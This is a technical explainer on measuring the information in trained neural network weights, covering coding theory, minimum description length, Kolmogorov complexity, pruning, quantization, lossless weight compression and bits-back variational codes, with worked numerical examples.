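# Description length of trained network weights and compression-based generalization bounds

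## What does it mean to count the bits in a trained network?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes an input, such as an image of a handwritten digit, passes it through layers of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps, and returns a probability for each possible answer. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's answers fit a set of examples. The average loss on those examples is the training loss. Engineers keep other examples out of training and compute the test loss on them to estimate the loss on new data. The generalization gap is the difference between the expected loss on new data and the training loss. A network that only stored its training examples would have a large gap.

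Large networks have more than enough weights to store their training examples in this way, yet their gaps are often small. One explanation is that a trained network holds much less information than its size suggests. Description length is a way to measure that information. It is the number of bits needed to send an object to a receiver who already has an agreed decoder. A short enough description of a network gives a mathematical limit on its gap, called a generalization bound. The bound depends on how the bits are counted, and there are several defensible ways to count them.

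### Codes and probabilities

A code assigns a string of bits to each thing a sender might send. Grünwald's tutorial, *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives an example with an alphabet of three symbols. If a = 0, b = 10 and c = 11, a receiver can read any message from left to right and always know where each symbol ends. If c is 01 instead, the message 010 could mean either "ab" or "ca". The first code is a prefix code, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another.

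Short codewords are scarce. A codeword of length L claims every bit string that starts with it, which is a fraction 2^(−L) of all strings, and in a prefix code no two codewords can claim the same string. The fractions therefore add up to at most one:

Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1

This is Kraft's inequality. In the three-symbol code the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, so adding a fourth symbol would require lengthening at least one of the existing codewords. Conversely, for any list of whole-number lengths that satisfies the inequality, there is a prefix code with those lengths.

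The whole subject rests on a correspondence between code lengths and probabilities. A prefix code with lengths L(x) defines probabilities P(x) = 2^(−L(x)), because these numbers are non-negative and sum to at most one. Conversely, any distribution P defines a prefix code with lengths L(x) = −log₂ P(x), rounded up to a whole bit, as an appendix to *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) sets out. An outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and an outcome with probability 1/1024 takes ten. The rounding hardly matters for long messages, because arithmetic coding encodes a whole sequence as one number inside an interval. Each symbol narrows the interval to a fraction equal to its probability, and the final code exceeds the ideal length by at most about two bits in total. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains the method step by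 step.

The usual training loss for a network that outputs probabilities is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. With base-2 logarithms, this is the number of bits needed to send the right answer using a code based on the network's probabilities. A code based on the wrong distribution uses extra bits, and the expected number of extra bits is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the one the code is based on.

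The two parties must fix the code before they see the data, or the bit count is meaningless. Grünwald points out that after seeing the data, one can always design a code that sends it as the single bit "1". If the code is chosen in advance, data is unlikely to compress much by luck. Whatever code is chosen, fewer than one in a million sequences of coin tosses will compress by more than 20 bits.

### The two-part code

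To use a trained network as a code, the sender must first get the network to the receiver. A two-part code does this explicitly, by describing a hypothesis H and then the data D with the help of H, for a total length of L(H) + L(D|H). The minimum description length principle is to choose the hypothesis with the smallest total. Jorma Rissanen introduced it in 1978, ten years after Wallace and Boulton published a closely related principle, and Peter Grünwald's 2007 book covers the theory in detail. The textbook example is fitting a curve to points. A high-degree polynomial can pass through every point, but its coefficients take many bits to send, while a straight line takes few bits but leaves large errors to correct. A polynomial of intermediate degree usually gives the smallest total.

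*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) applies this accounting to MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits with 60,000 training examples. Alice has the images and their labels, and Bob has only the images. Without a model, Alice can treat the ten digits as equally likely and send each label in log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, or about 199,000 bits for all 60,000 labels. Suppose instead that she trains a network with a million weights and sends it first. At 32 bits per weight, a common storage format, the weights alone take 32 million bits, about 160 times as many as the labels. Even a network that predicted every label with certainty could save Alice at most 199,000 bits, so she would have to describe the weights in less than a fifth of a bit each to break even.

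Under the naive code, which treats every setting of the weights as equally likely, the network takes 32 million bits and is a very poor description of the labels. Minimum description length would then seem to imply that the network has learned nothing useful. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, attribute this apparent conflict to the naive code. Blier and Ollivier found far shorter codes, including some that never write out the weights.

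Neither the number of weights in a network nor their size determines how many bits are needed to describe it. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) observe that a network could in principle hide an entire text in the digits of a single very precise weight. Their code writes each weight as a fraction, with a prefix code for the numerator and the denominator. It gives 0.1 a short description, because 0.1 is 1/10, but gives the smaller number 0.02234 a long one, because 0.02234 is 1117/50,000. Ordinary binary floating point, by contrast, cannot represent 0.1 exactly. A code based on a different idea of which numbers are simple would give a different total, and Grünwald treats this freedom in choosing L(H) as the main weakness of the basic two-part method.

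### The shortest possible code

One way to avoid an arbitrary choice of code is to allow every code. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it and stops. This length depends on the programming language, but for any two general-purpose languages it differs by at most the length of a translator between them, however long the object is. For large objects, Kolmogorov complexity therefore looks like the true information content.

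No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, gives the proof, which is a version of an old paradox. Suppose a program could compute the complexity of any string. Then a slightly longer program could find and print the first string whose complexity is at least m. Specifying m takes only about log m bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length, so the program describes the string in roughly log m bits. For large m, this contradicts the string's complexity being at least m.

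One can still approximate Kolmogorov complexity from above by running all short programs for longer and longer and keeping the shortest that has printed the target so far. In practice, people use an ordinary compressor. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) states formally that the length of any compressor's output is an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant that depends on the compressor. Neither method shows how far the bound is above the true value, and no computable procedure converges to that value from below. Vitányi's working assumption for natural data is that their regularities are mostly of the kind that good compressors find. That assumption is much riskier for trained weights, which may have no regularities a compressor can detect even when a short program generates them. A short code for a network therefore proves that the network is simple, relative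 to the decoder, but failing to find one is little evidence that the network is complex.

### What sender and receiver already share

A code length always depends on what the receiver already has. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a language model with seven billion weights, to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia. The text shrinks to 8.9% of its original size if the receiver already has the model. Sending the model too, at two bytes per weight, raises the total to 1,408.9%.

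In work on trained networks, the two parties usually agree on more than a decoder. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists the architecture (the layout of the layers and connections), the initial weights, the training procedure with all its settings, and the inputs without their labels. The initial weights are random numbers from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Two parties who share the generator and the seed can therefore reproduce all the initial weights without sending any of them, whereas a million random numbers from coin tosses would be incompressible.

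All of this is legitimate as long as the sender and receiver agree on it without looking at the training labels. But two published code lengths for the same network may differ only because one receiver started with more information. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, compare the choice of code to the choice of a unit of measurement. The comparison seems slightly too generous, since a change of unit rescales every length by the same factor, while a change of code can shorten one network's description and lengthen another's.

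### Lossless and lossy codes

A lossless code returns every weight exactly. Most large language models store their weights in a 16-bit format called BF16, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the rough magnitude) and seven for the remaining digits. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) found that the eight exponent bits carry about 2.6 bits of information, because a few magnitudes account for nearly all weights. Entropy coding, which gives frequent values shorter codewords, shrank Llama-3.1-405B, a model with 405 billion weights, from 811.71 to 551.22 gigabytes and left its outputs identical to the last bit. *ZipServ* (2026) reports nearly the same amount of information in the exponent, 2.57 to 2.74 bits, for models from three other releases.

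That 30% saving mostly reflects the number format rather than what the model has learned, and random weights would shrink about as much. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculated in *LCT* that random numbers from a standard bell curve, rounded to BF16, have an exponent entropy of 2.545 bits and a total of 10.464 bits out of 16. The trained weights they measured, from the language model Nemotron-H-8B, had exponent entropies of 2.58 to 2.70 bits.

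Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, and quantization, which rounds them to a few allowed values, are lossy codes because they return a network that differs from the original. Grünwald allows only lossless codes in minimum description length. Rounded weights can still meet this requirement, because a file of them is a lossless code for the rounded network, even though it is a lossy code for the original. Any guarantee that follows from the code length applies to the compressed network, since that is the one the receiver recovers. The guarantee doesn't cover the original unless someone also shows that the two networks behave alike.

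### Four quantities under one name

Researchers speak of "the information in a network" and may mean any of four things.

The crudest count is the size of the stored file. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, put a model with eight billion weights at around 32 gigabytes, or four bytes per weight. Zhang and colleagues list a model with the same number of weights at 16 gigabytes, because it uses two bytes per weight. File size determines how much memory is needed to store the model, but it doesn't measure how much the model has learned.

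The shortest code for the exact weights can be vastly smaller than the file that stores them. If a seeded generator produces the million weights of an untrained network, the file occupies 32 million bits, but a short program containing the seed reproduces all of it. If the network is then trained on a handful of examples, it must still be highly compressible, since a receiver with the same seed and training procedure needs only those examples to rebuild it. But a compressor that used only the final weights would miss nearly all of this simplicity, because the weights typically contain few zeros and no other simple pattern, and they can be rounded only so far before the network's outputs change. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case, with billions of weights, to show this problem with compressing weights directly.

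One can also ask for the shortest code for any network that behaves almost the same. This length can never exceed that of the shortest exact code, because the original network is itself a candidate. Achille and colleagues argue for a measure of this kind on the ground that most weights barely matter: if one can disturb a weight without changing the loss, then it holds no information about the task. They choose a distribution P over weights before seeing the data and a distribution Q afterwards, and minimize

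(expected training loss under Q) + β × KL(Q‖P)

The KL term is the information in the weights. A wide Q specifies the weights less precisely and so takes fewer bits, and β sets how much extra loss one will accept to save a bit. The result is a curve that gives the number of bits at each level of loss, so a single figure is meaningless without the accepted loss. Qiu and colleagues reach about one bit per weight for language models trained with a standard balance of model size and data. They encode a second network that learns to imitate the original model.

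The last quantity to count is the information that the weights retain about the particular training set. In Shannon's theory this is the mutual information between weights and data, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, averaged over all the training sets that might have occurred. Achille and colleagues showed that it equals the expected KL term when P is the best possible choice, so no P chosen in advance can make the expected KL term smaller. Finding that P would require knowledge of all the possible training sets, but in practice only one is available. Yang and colleagues note that the mutual information is infinite for some deterministic training procedures.

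Morris and colleagues measured retention on a single model by training small language models on random sequences. These sequences have no pattern to learn, so any bits a model saves in encoding them must come from having stored them. The saving rose with the amount of data and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Moving from 16-bit to 32-bit weights doubled the file size but raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. These averages come from networks with 80,000 to seven million weights, and they measure what training stored, which may be less than the weights could hold.

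The 3.6 bits reported by Morris and colleagues is a ceiling that networks reach when they have only noise to memorize. It is compatible with the one bit reported by Qiu and colleagues, which is the length of a particular code for networks trained on text, most of which stay well below the ceiling. The Occam bound, the simplest guarantee about new data, uses the length of an actual prefix code for a specific compressed model, and a longer code gives a weaker guarantee. Neither the file size nor an estimate of memorization is enough on its own for a guarantee of this kind.

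## How far can pruning, quantization and coding shorten the weights?

The most direct way to shorten a network's description is to change its weights so that they take fewer bits to write down. Engineers developed most methods for this to fit large networks onto phones and graphics cards, not to study description length. But any file from which a receiver can rebuild a working network is a code for that network, so the file's size is an upper bound on the network's description length.

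### Pruning, sharing and coding

In the classic pipeline, the engineer takes a trained network and sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero, on the rough assumption that a weight close to zero contributes little to the output. This pruning usually lowers accuracy somewhat, so the engineer retrains the remaining weights with the zeros held fixed, and may repeat the cycle several times. The remaining weights still take 32 bits each. To shorten them, the engineer groups their values into, say, 32 clusters and replaces each weight with the centre of its cluster. Each weight then needs only a 5-bit index into a table of 32 shared numbers, and further training can adjust the table. Finally, entropy coding gives short codewords to the most common indices and to the most common gaps between remaining weights.

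Song Han, Huizi Mao and William Dally combined these steps in 2015 under the name Deep Compression. They tried it on AlexNet and VGG-16, two image classifiers trained on the labelled photographs in ImageNet. Pruning left about one connection in nine in AlexNet and one in thirteen in VGG-16, and sharing values reduced the storage for each remaining connection from 32 bits to about 5. AlexNet shrank 35-fold, from 240 to 6.9 megabytes, and VGG-16 shrank 49-fold, from 552 to 11.3 megabytes, with no loss of accuracy. Averaged over all the original weights, that is about 0.9 bits per weight for AlexNet and 0.7 for VGG-16.

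Much of the cost of a pruned network lies in stating which weights survived. Suppose that k of N weights survive and that each takes one of 2^b shared values. There are C(N, k) ways to choose the survivors. If the sender and receiver number these choices in an agreed order, the sender can transmit the network in

log₂ C(N, k) + k·b bits

With N = 1,000,000, k = 100,000 and b = 5, the positions take about 469,000 bits and the values take 500,000. The total is about 1/33 of the 32 million bits of raw storage. Sending k and the table of shared values adds only about a thousand bits. If the positions took no bits, the total would be 1/64 of raw storage. Pruning more weights shortens the description less than proportionally, because each remaining weight takes more bits to locate. With 1% of the weights left, each position takes about 8 bits, compared with 4.7 bits at 10%.

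If pruning leaves one weight in nine and each remaining weight has a 5-bit value, the formula gives about 9.5 bits per remaining weight. Deep Compression used about 8.3 for AlexNet. The formula assumes that all positions and all values are equally likely. In a real network, some layers are much sparser than others and some values are much more common, and entropy coding can exploit both.

The weights that pruning removes may not have been needed for training either. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) pruned small image classifiers, reset the surviving weights to their initial random values, and retrained the remaining subnetworks. They found subnetworks, which they called winning tickets, that had at most 10–20% of the original weights and reached the original accuracy in no more training steps. A network for MNIST digits, with 266,000 weights, matched its original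 accuracy with only 3.6% of them. These results depended on the initial values. When its subnetworks were given new random values, their test accuracy fell below the original's with 21% of the weights left, whereas the winning tickets' accuracy didn't fall below it until 2.9% were left.

The positions of that 3.6% take about 59,500 bits. A receiver who shares the random seed already has the initial values, so those bits fully describe the winning ticket before training. The receiver lacks the labels needed to train it, so the sender must also transmit the trained values. If 5 bits per value were enough, this would add about 48,000 bits, for a total of 107,000, well below the 199,000 bits that the MNIST labels take without any model. The 5 bits are a guess, because Frankle and Carbin didn't round their weights. Still, the example suggests that a heavily pruned network could be a good description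 of its training labels, though not at 32 bits per weight.

### Why pruning gave way to rounding

The recipe suited AlexNet and VGG-16, which kept most of their weights in a few very wide layers and tolerated heavy pruning. It suits language models less well. Repeatedly retraining a model with hundreds of billions of weights takes a lot of compute, and without retraining these models usually tolerate much less pruning. By the sparse-code formula, if only half the weights can be removed, recording the positions of the rest takes one bit per original weight, and storing their values at 4 bits each adds two more. The same three bits per weight could instead store every weight, rounded to one of eight values.

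Low-rank factorization can also shorten the weights. It replaces an m × n weight matrix with the product of an m × r matrix and an r × n matrix, which together hold r(m + n) numbers. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this saves space only if r is below 2,048. How far r can fall depends on the matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches inputs along its main directions. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (Xu, 2026) summarizes them by the stable rank, which is the sum of their squares divided by the largest square. A stable rank near one means that a single direction dominates and the matrix is easy to factorize. Xu multiplied the stable rank by the fraction of weights kept and used the product to predict how much accuracy several Qwen3 and Gemma3 language models would lose. For one factorization method, the predictions had a correlation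 of 0.89 with the actual losses in attention layers, the parts of the model that combine information from different words. For plain truncation, even the best formula reached a correlation of only 0.28 overall.

Qiu and colleagues consider quantization the best of these approaches for language models, judged by performance per bit. It is also the one engineers use most widely to make the models cheaper to run.

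### What lossless coding finds

Lossless coding saves far less than rounding, because it must return every weight exactly. In *NeuralZip*, Bravo, Horváth and colleagues (2026) measured the three fields of the 16-bit format BF16 in several language, vision and speech models. The sign carried nearly its full 1 bit of information and the digits after the leading one carried about 6.97 of their 7 bits, but the exponent carried only 2.69 to 3.35 of its 8. Xu puts the total at roughly 10 to 12 bits per weight, and *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) gives 11 to 12.

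The exponent compresses well because each step in it covers a doubling of magnitude, and ordinary data spans few doublings. Among random numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, about 30% have a magnitude between 1/2 and 1, 27% between 1 and 2, and 19% between 1/4 and 1/2. The seven most common exponents cover 97.5% of the numbers. *ZipServ* found that the top seven covered 96.4% of the weights in Llama-3 and 97.4% in a Mistral model with 24 billion weights. The overall size of the weights hardly matters because, as Zhu and colleagues show, multiplying all the weights by a constant moves every exponent by the same amount, give or take one step.

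Random numbers show the same concentration, but researchers have looked for its cause in training. In *To Compress or Not?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the random updates of gradient descent add up to weights that follow a particular family of heavy-tailed distributions. From this they derive an upper limit of 2.67 bits on the exponent's entropy in the case closest to a bell curve. All the whole-model figures from Bravo and colleagues exceed this limit, perhaps because they pool layers whose weights differ in scale. *ZipNN* (2024) gives a simpler explanation, that weights start in a narrow range and training rarely moves them out of it.

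Bravo and colleagues suspected that the optimizer, the rule that turns the loss into weight updates, causes the exponents to concentrate on a few values. They tracked exponent entropy through the first 1,000 updates of four networks trained from random weights. In the simplest network and in the transformers, the design behind most language models, entropy rose most under the optimizer Adam. It stayed fairly level under AdamW and Muon. If training were creating the concentration, we would expect entropy to fall, so the experiment seems to favour the explanation in *ZipNN*.

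A commenter on the forum post *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes* guessed that ZIP saves space on network weights for "kinda boring reasons", because standard number formats are inefficient for bell curves. The commenter proposed compressing a trained network and random numbers of the same shape, then comparing the results. Zhu and colleagues made what amounts to this comparison for an ideal coder. They found nearly equal entropies for random and trained exponents, which supports the guess. ZIP itself also searches for repeated strings, but *ZipNN* reports that the repeats it finds in weights are mostly due to chance. Lossless compression also saves less when the format is less wasteful. It saves about 30% in BF16, but 9.8–14.8% for the language models that Yang, Zhang and their co-workers tested in an 8-bit format.

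These entropy figures also ignore the order of the weights. Shuffling all the weights in a network would destroy it but leave the count of each exponent, and so the entropy, unchanged. A figure of 10 to 12 bits per weight therefore can't show how much the network has learned. Bravo and colleagues looked for order by coding neighbouring exponents together. Coding them in pairs saved 0.007 to 0.235 bits per exponent, and coding them in fours saved 0.016 to 0.429. Some of that saving may only reflect differences in scale between parts of the network.

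### Are trained weights simpler than random ones?

A fairer comparison needs a measure that depends on how the weights are arranged. *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs* (Bakhtiarifard, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates Kolmogorov complexity with the block decomposition method, which cuts a string of bits into small blocks and looks up the complexity of each distinct block in a table. Other researchers built the table by running a very large number of tiny programs and counting a block as simple if many programs printed it. A repeated block adds its own complexity only once, plus the logarithm of the number of repeats, so the estimate falls when patterns recur. The paper applies the method to 200 pretrained models with up to 100 million weights and reports that trained weights are less complex than the random weights from which training starts.

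This is evidence of repeated patterns in trained weights, but it is weak evidence about Kolmogorov complexity. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues acknowledge that the method is designed mainly for binary objects, and that for large models its estimate approaches ordinary entropy and becomes uninformative. A more basic problem is that the estimate is lower for trained weights than for initial ones, while the true complexity is probably higher. A seed is enough to reproduce the initial weights, so their true complexity is tiny, and training then adds information from the data. The estimate does not reflect this because a random number generator cannot be detected from a table of small blocks.

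The same researchers also force networks to be repetitive. Their method, Mosaic-of-Motifs, divides N weights into m blocks of s weights each and makes every block a copy of one of k shared patterns. With q bits per stored number, the whole network takes about

k·s·q + m·⌈log₂ k⌉ bits

where the first term covers the patterns and the second lists which pattern goes where. On Tiny-ViT, a small image classifier, they used blocks of two weights and one pattern for every twenty blocks. The network reached 86.99% accuracy, against 86.56% without the constraint, with a code about three times shorter than raw storage. If the raw weights take 32 bits, that is still 10.6 bits per weight, far more than good rounding needs. The formula overstates the cost somewhat, because it gives every pattern an index of the same length. In a run with blocks of four, the most popular tenth of the patterns accounted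 for 22% of the blocks after one pass through the data and 35% after 200, so entropy coding would shorten the list.

The sign is the part of a weight that most resembles noise. *Sign Lock-In* (2026) examined three pretrained networks, including a language model with 1.1 billion weights, and found sign patterns close to independent coin tosses. In a language model trained from scratch, most signs never changed from their random starting values. A compressor given only the final weights must therefore use about one bit for the sign of every weight it keeps. Deep Compression got below one bit per original weight only because most of its weights were zero and had no sign. If the receiver also had the random seed, the sender would only have to list the signs that flipped, which would take about 0.47 bits per weight if one in ten had flipped.

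### Rounding a language model

Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a trained model without retraining it. The simplest version rounds each weight to the nearest allowed value. Elias Frantar and colleagues introduced a better method in 2022, called GPTQ or OPTQ, which rounds the weights one at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error. It needs a small sample of typical inputs, called a calibration set, to calculate the adjustments.

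For example, suppose a unit computes 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂, its weights must be rounded to whole numbers, and x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the calibration set. Rounding each weight separately gives 1 and 1, so when both inputs are 1, the output is 2 instead of 1.2. GPTQ rounds the first weight up to 1 and subtracts the excess of 0.4 from the second weight, which becomes 0.2 and rounds to 0. The output is then 1, which reduces the error from 0.8 to 0.2.

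In general, let X be the matrix of calibration inputs, with one column for each weight. George and Saab (2026), in *Generalization Behavior of OPTQ and the Role of Regularization*, write out the update. If rounding weight i introduces an error α, the algorithm adds α·z to the weights it has not yet rounded, choosing z to minimize

‖X_i + X_{>i} z‖²

where X_i is the column for weight i and X_{>i} holds the columns for the remaining weights. This is an ordinary least-squares problem. In the two-weight example the columns are identical, so z = −1.

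The gain over plain rounding can be large. Frantar and colleagues tested GPTQ on OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, and measured its perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits the model needs to encode a token (a word or piece of a word). With 4-bit weights, plain rounding raised the perplexity from 8.34 to 10.54, which added about 0.34 bits per token. GPTQ raised it only to 8.37, which added about 0.005 bits. At 3 bits per weight, GPTQ reached 8.68, an extra 0.06 bits per token. The file is slightly larger than these bit widths imply when the format also stores a scale for each group of weights. For example, a 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds an eighth of a bit per weight.

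George and Saab name two later methods that build on this update. QuIP first applies random rotations so that no small group of weights matters much more than the rest, and Qronos also corrects for errors from layers already rounded. According to Qiu and colleagues, the best methods now reach 4 bits per weight or fewer with minor loss. Entropy coding can shorten the rounded weights a little more, because values near the middle of the range are more common than extreme ones. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* reports much larger savings, with some 4-bit formats using six to ten times as many bits as their entropy requires. A ratio of six would leave less than 0.7 bits per weight, which is possible only if most weights round to the same value. That can happen when a few extreme weights stretch the scale, in which case the redundancy mostly comes from a poor choice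 of scale.

The compensation step can overfit the calibration set. In the two-weight example, an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 should give 0. Plain rounding gives 0, but GPTQ gives 1, because the two inputs always moved together in the calibration set. George and Saab study this overfitting and the standard remedy, which adds a penalty λ for moving the weights far from their original values. Let R be the greatest length of any input vector, N the number of weights rounded together, and ε an accepted probability of failure. If λ exceeds 2R² log(N/ε), the expected squared error on new inputs is at most a fixed multiple of the penalized error on the calibration set. When λ is four times that threshold, the multiple is 2. This guarantee covers how closely the rounded layer matches the original layer, not whether the original network's answers are right.

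### Storage capacity is a different measurement

Rounding begins to noticeably harm a model at around 3 or 4 bits per weight, close to the ceiling of about 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues measured with random sequences. The two measurements come from very different models, and nobody has shown that a limit on stored information explains the harm from rounding.

In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured capacity using facts instead of random sequences. They generated biographies of imaginary people with random details such as birth dates, home towns and employers, so they could calculate how many bits of factual information the text contained. They then trained language models of various sizes and tested how many of the facts each model could recall. Models that had seen each fact about 1,000 times stored around 2 bits per weight, and rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce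 this. Models that had seen each fact about 100 times stored closer to 1 bit per weight. Measured capacity may be lower for facts than for random sequences because the model must also be able to produce a fact when asked about it, though differences in training could explain some of the gap.

A model with eight billion weights can store at most 2 gigabytes of facts, at 2 bits per weight, or 3.6 gigabytes of random sequences, at 3.6 bits per weight. A 4-bit file of the same model takes up 4 gigabytes. Neither the capacity limits nor the file size measures how much a particular model has learned.

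### When the code length only tracks the number of weights

Suppose someone trains a randomly initialized network with a billion weights on ten pages of text. At 3,000 characters a page and 8 bits a character, the pages take 240,000 bits. A receiver who already has the seed and the training procedure can rebuild the network exactly from the pages. Storing the weights at 4 bits each takes 4 billion bits, over 16,000 times as many.

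Better pruning or rounding is unlikely to close a gap of that size. Qiu and colleagues point out that such weights are typically neither sparse nor low-rank, and that there is a limit to how coarsely they can be rounded. Doubling the network to two billion weights would double the length of the 4-bit file, while the training text would remain the same ten pages.

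## Can the bits be counted without writing out each weight?

A stored file records every weight to the format's full precision, including digits that have no effect on the network's answers. One alternative is to count only the digits that affect the answers. Another is to send no weights and let the receiver rebuild the network by training it on data that the sender transmits step by step. The two methods can give very different bit counts for the same task.

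### Paying only for precision

In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp proposed training networks with noisy weights. The network draws each weight from a bell curve with its own mean and standard deviation. A noisier weight takes fewer bits to describe but makes predictions worse, so training adjusts the noise to balance the two. They started from the idea that a network generalizes well if its weights contain much less information than the outputs in the training examples.

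It is not obvious that noise saves any bits, because the sender must still transmit some particular value for each weight. The answer is the bits-back argument, which Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace to Wallace in 1990 and then to Hinton and van Camp. Before training, Alice and Bob agree on a distribution P over weights, called the prior. Training gives Alice a second, usually narrower distribution Q. She and Bob then do the following:

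1. Alice takes some random-looking bits, such as another compressed message that she wants to send Bob anyway, and uses them to pick a weight w from Q.
2. She sends w on a very fine grid, using a code based on P. She then sends the training labels, using a code based on the network's predictions.
3. Bob decodes the weights and the labels. He now has all of Alice's training data, so he can run the same training procedure and find Q.
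4. From Q and w, Bob works out which bits Alice used to pick w, and so he receives her other message at no extra cost.

If the grid spacing is δ, Alice spends −log₂(P(w)δ) bits on the weight and Bob gets −log₂(Q(w)δ) bits back. The spacing cancels, and the average net cost is

E_Q[log₂ (Q(w)/P(w))] = KL(Q‖P)

Suppose the prior for a weight is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Q is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. The cost in bits is then

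[−ln s + (s² + μ² − 1)/2] / ln 2

If μ = 0.5, s = 0.1 and the grid spacing is 2^(−20), about one millionth, Alice sends 21.5 bits on average and Bob recovers 18.7, so the weight needs a net 2.8 bits. A finer grid would increase the bits sent and recovered equally. If s is 0.01 instead, the weight needs a net 6.1 bits, because ten times the precision takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 more bits. A weight that the data do not constrain at all can keep Q equal to P and needs no net bits.

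Adding the expected cost of the labels gives the full length of the message:

KL(Q‖P) + E_Q[bits for the labels]

This scheme, called the variational code, makes the same trade-off as the objective Achille and colleagues use to define the information in weights, with β set to 1 and the loss summed over the training set. Gradient descent can minimize the code's length directly by adjusting the mean and standard deviation of every weight. Early versions worked only for a few simple architectures, and *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* extended the method to most networks in 2011.

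Researchers usually give each weight its own independent bell curve, which can waste bits. Suppose the output depends only on the sum of two weights. The data then fix the sum precisely but leave the difference free, so an efficient Q would let the two weights vary widely in opposite directions. Independent curves cannot link the weights this way, so both must be narrow to keep the sum accurate, and Alice uses bits to specify a difference that has no effect on the output.

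### Flat minima and the rescaling objection

The precision that a weight needs depends on how fast the loss rises around its best value. Suppose that moving a weight from 0.5 to w raises the total cost of the labels by h(w − 0.5)²/2, in natural-logarithm units. With the same prior as before, the total message is shortest when

s = 1/√(1 + h)

A curvature h of 99 gives the standard deviation of 0.1 in the example above, and a curvature of 9,999 gives 0.01. A weight takes fewer bits when the loss is flatter. The curvature of the total loss grows in proportion to the number of examples, so quadrupling the data adds about one bit per weight. For d weights and n examples, the total is roughly (d/2) log₂ n bits, a classical formula in the theory of description length.

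Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Flat Minima* (1997) turned this into a training method. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant, and designed an algorithm to search for one. They argued from description length that such a region corresponds to a simple network, which should overfit less. The argument does not require the weights to follow bell curves.

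In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected that flatness depends on how the network is parameterized. Suppose a hidden unit computes v·max(0, u·x). Multiplying u by 100 and dividing v by 100 leaves the output the same for every input. But if u = v = 1 and x = 1, raising v by 0.01 changes the output from 1 to 1.01, while if u = 100 and v = 0.01, the same change doubles the output. The rescaled network's loss is therefore much sharper in the direction of v, though its test error is unchanged. Since such rescaling can make almost any minimum arbitrarily sharp, sharpness alone cannot explain why a network generalizes badly.

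The objection is weaker against description length than against flatness. KL(Q‖P) depends on where the weights lie under the prior as well as on how precisely Alice must specify them. A weight of 100 takes more than 7,000 bits under the prior used above, so the rescaled network has a very long description. But Alice can send the equivalent network with u = v = 1 instead, and Bob gets the same function, so the long code for the rescaled version is not evidence that the function is complex.

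Another reply is to measure each change in the weights relative to their size, or by how much it changes the network's predictions, so that rescaling makes no difference. This fixes the definition of flatness, but flatness may still not predict generalization well. In 2023, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues tested several rescaling-invariant measures of sharpness on image and language models and found that the measures did not correlate well with generalization.

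### Counting the flat directions

The formula (d/2) log₂ n assumes that the loss rises in every direction from the minimum, like a bowl, but this is not true of neural networks. In the hidden-unit example, multiplying u and dividing v by the same positive number leaves the loss unchanged, so the equally good weights form a curve. Singular learning theory is the branch of statistics that studies such models. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Urdshals, Lau and colleagues use it to extend the formula to neural networks.

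The local learning coefficient, λ, replaces d/2. It is the exponent that describes how fast the region of good weights around a minimum shrinks as the loss threshold tightens: the volume of weights with a loss within ε of the minimum scales roughly as ε^λ. For two weights with loss w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, the region is a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. A quadratic bowl in d dimensions gives λ = d/2, and flat directions lower the value. Picking out the region takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits, because its share of the space shrinks roughly as ε^λ. A fixed rescaling of the weights multiplies every such volume by a constant and does not change the exponent, so the objection of Dinh and colleagues does not apply to λ.

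Urdshals and colleagues prove that there is a two-part code whose length exceeds that of the ideal code, the one based on the true distribution of the data, by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

where m is a whole number that comes from the same volume calculation. The code gives shorter codewords to distributions that occupy more of the weight space. It specifies them to an accuracy ε of about 1/n, since finer distinctions would cost more bits than they save. The proof assumes that the examples are independent, that the network can represent the true distribution exactly, and that no outcome has a probability below some fixed minimum. Urdshals and colleagues call independence a severe restriction for language. The theorem also gives no practical way to write the code for a large network, because the sender would need to know the relevant volumes.

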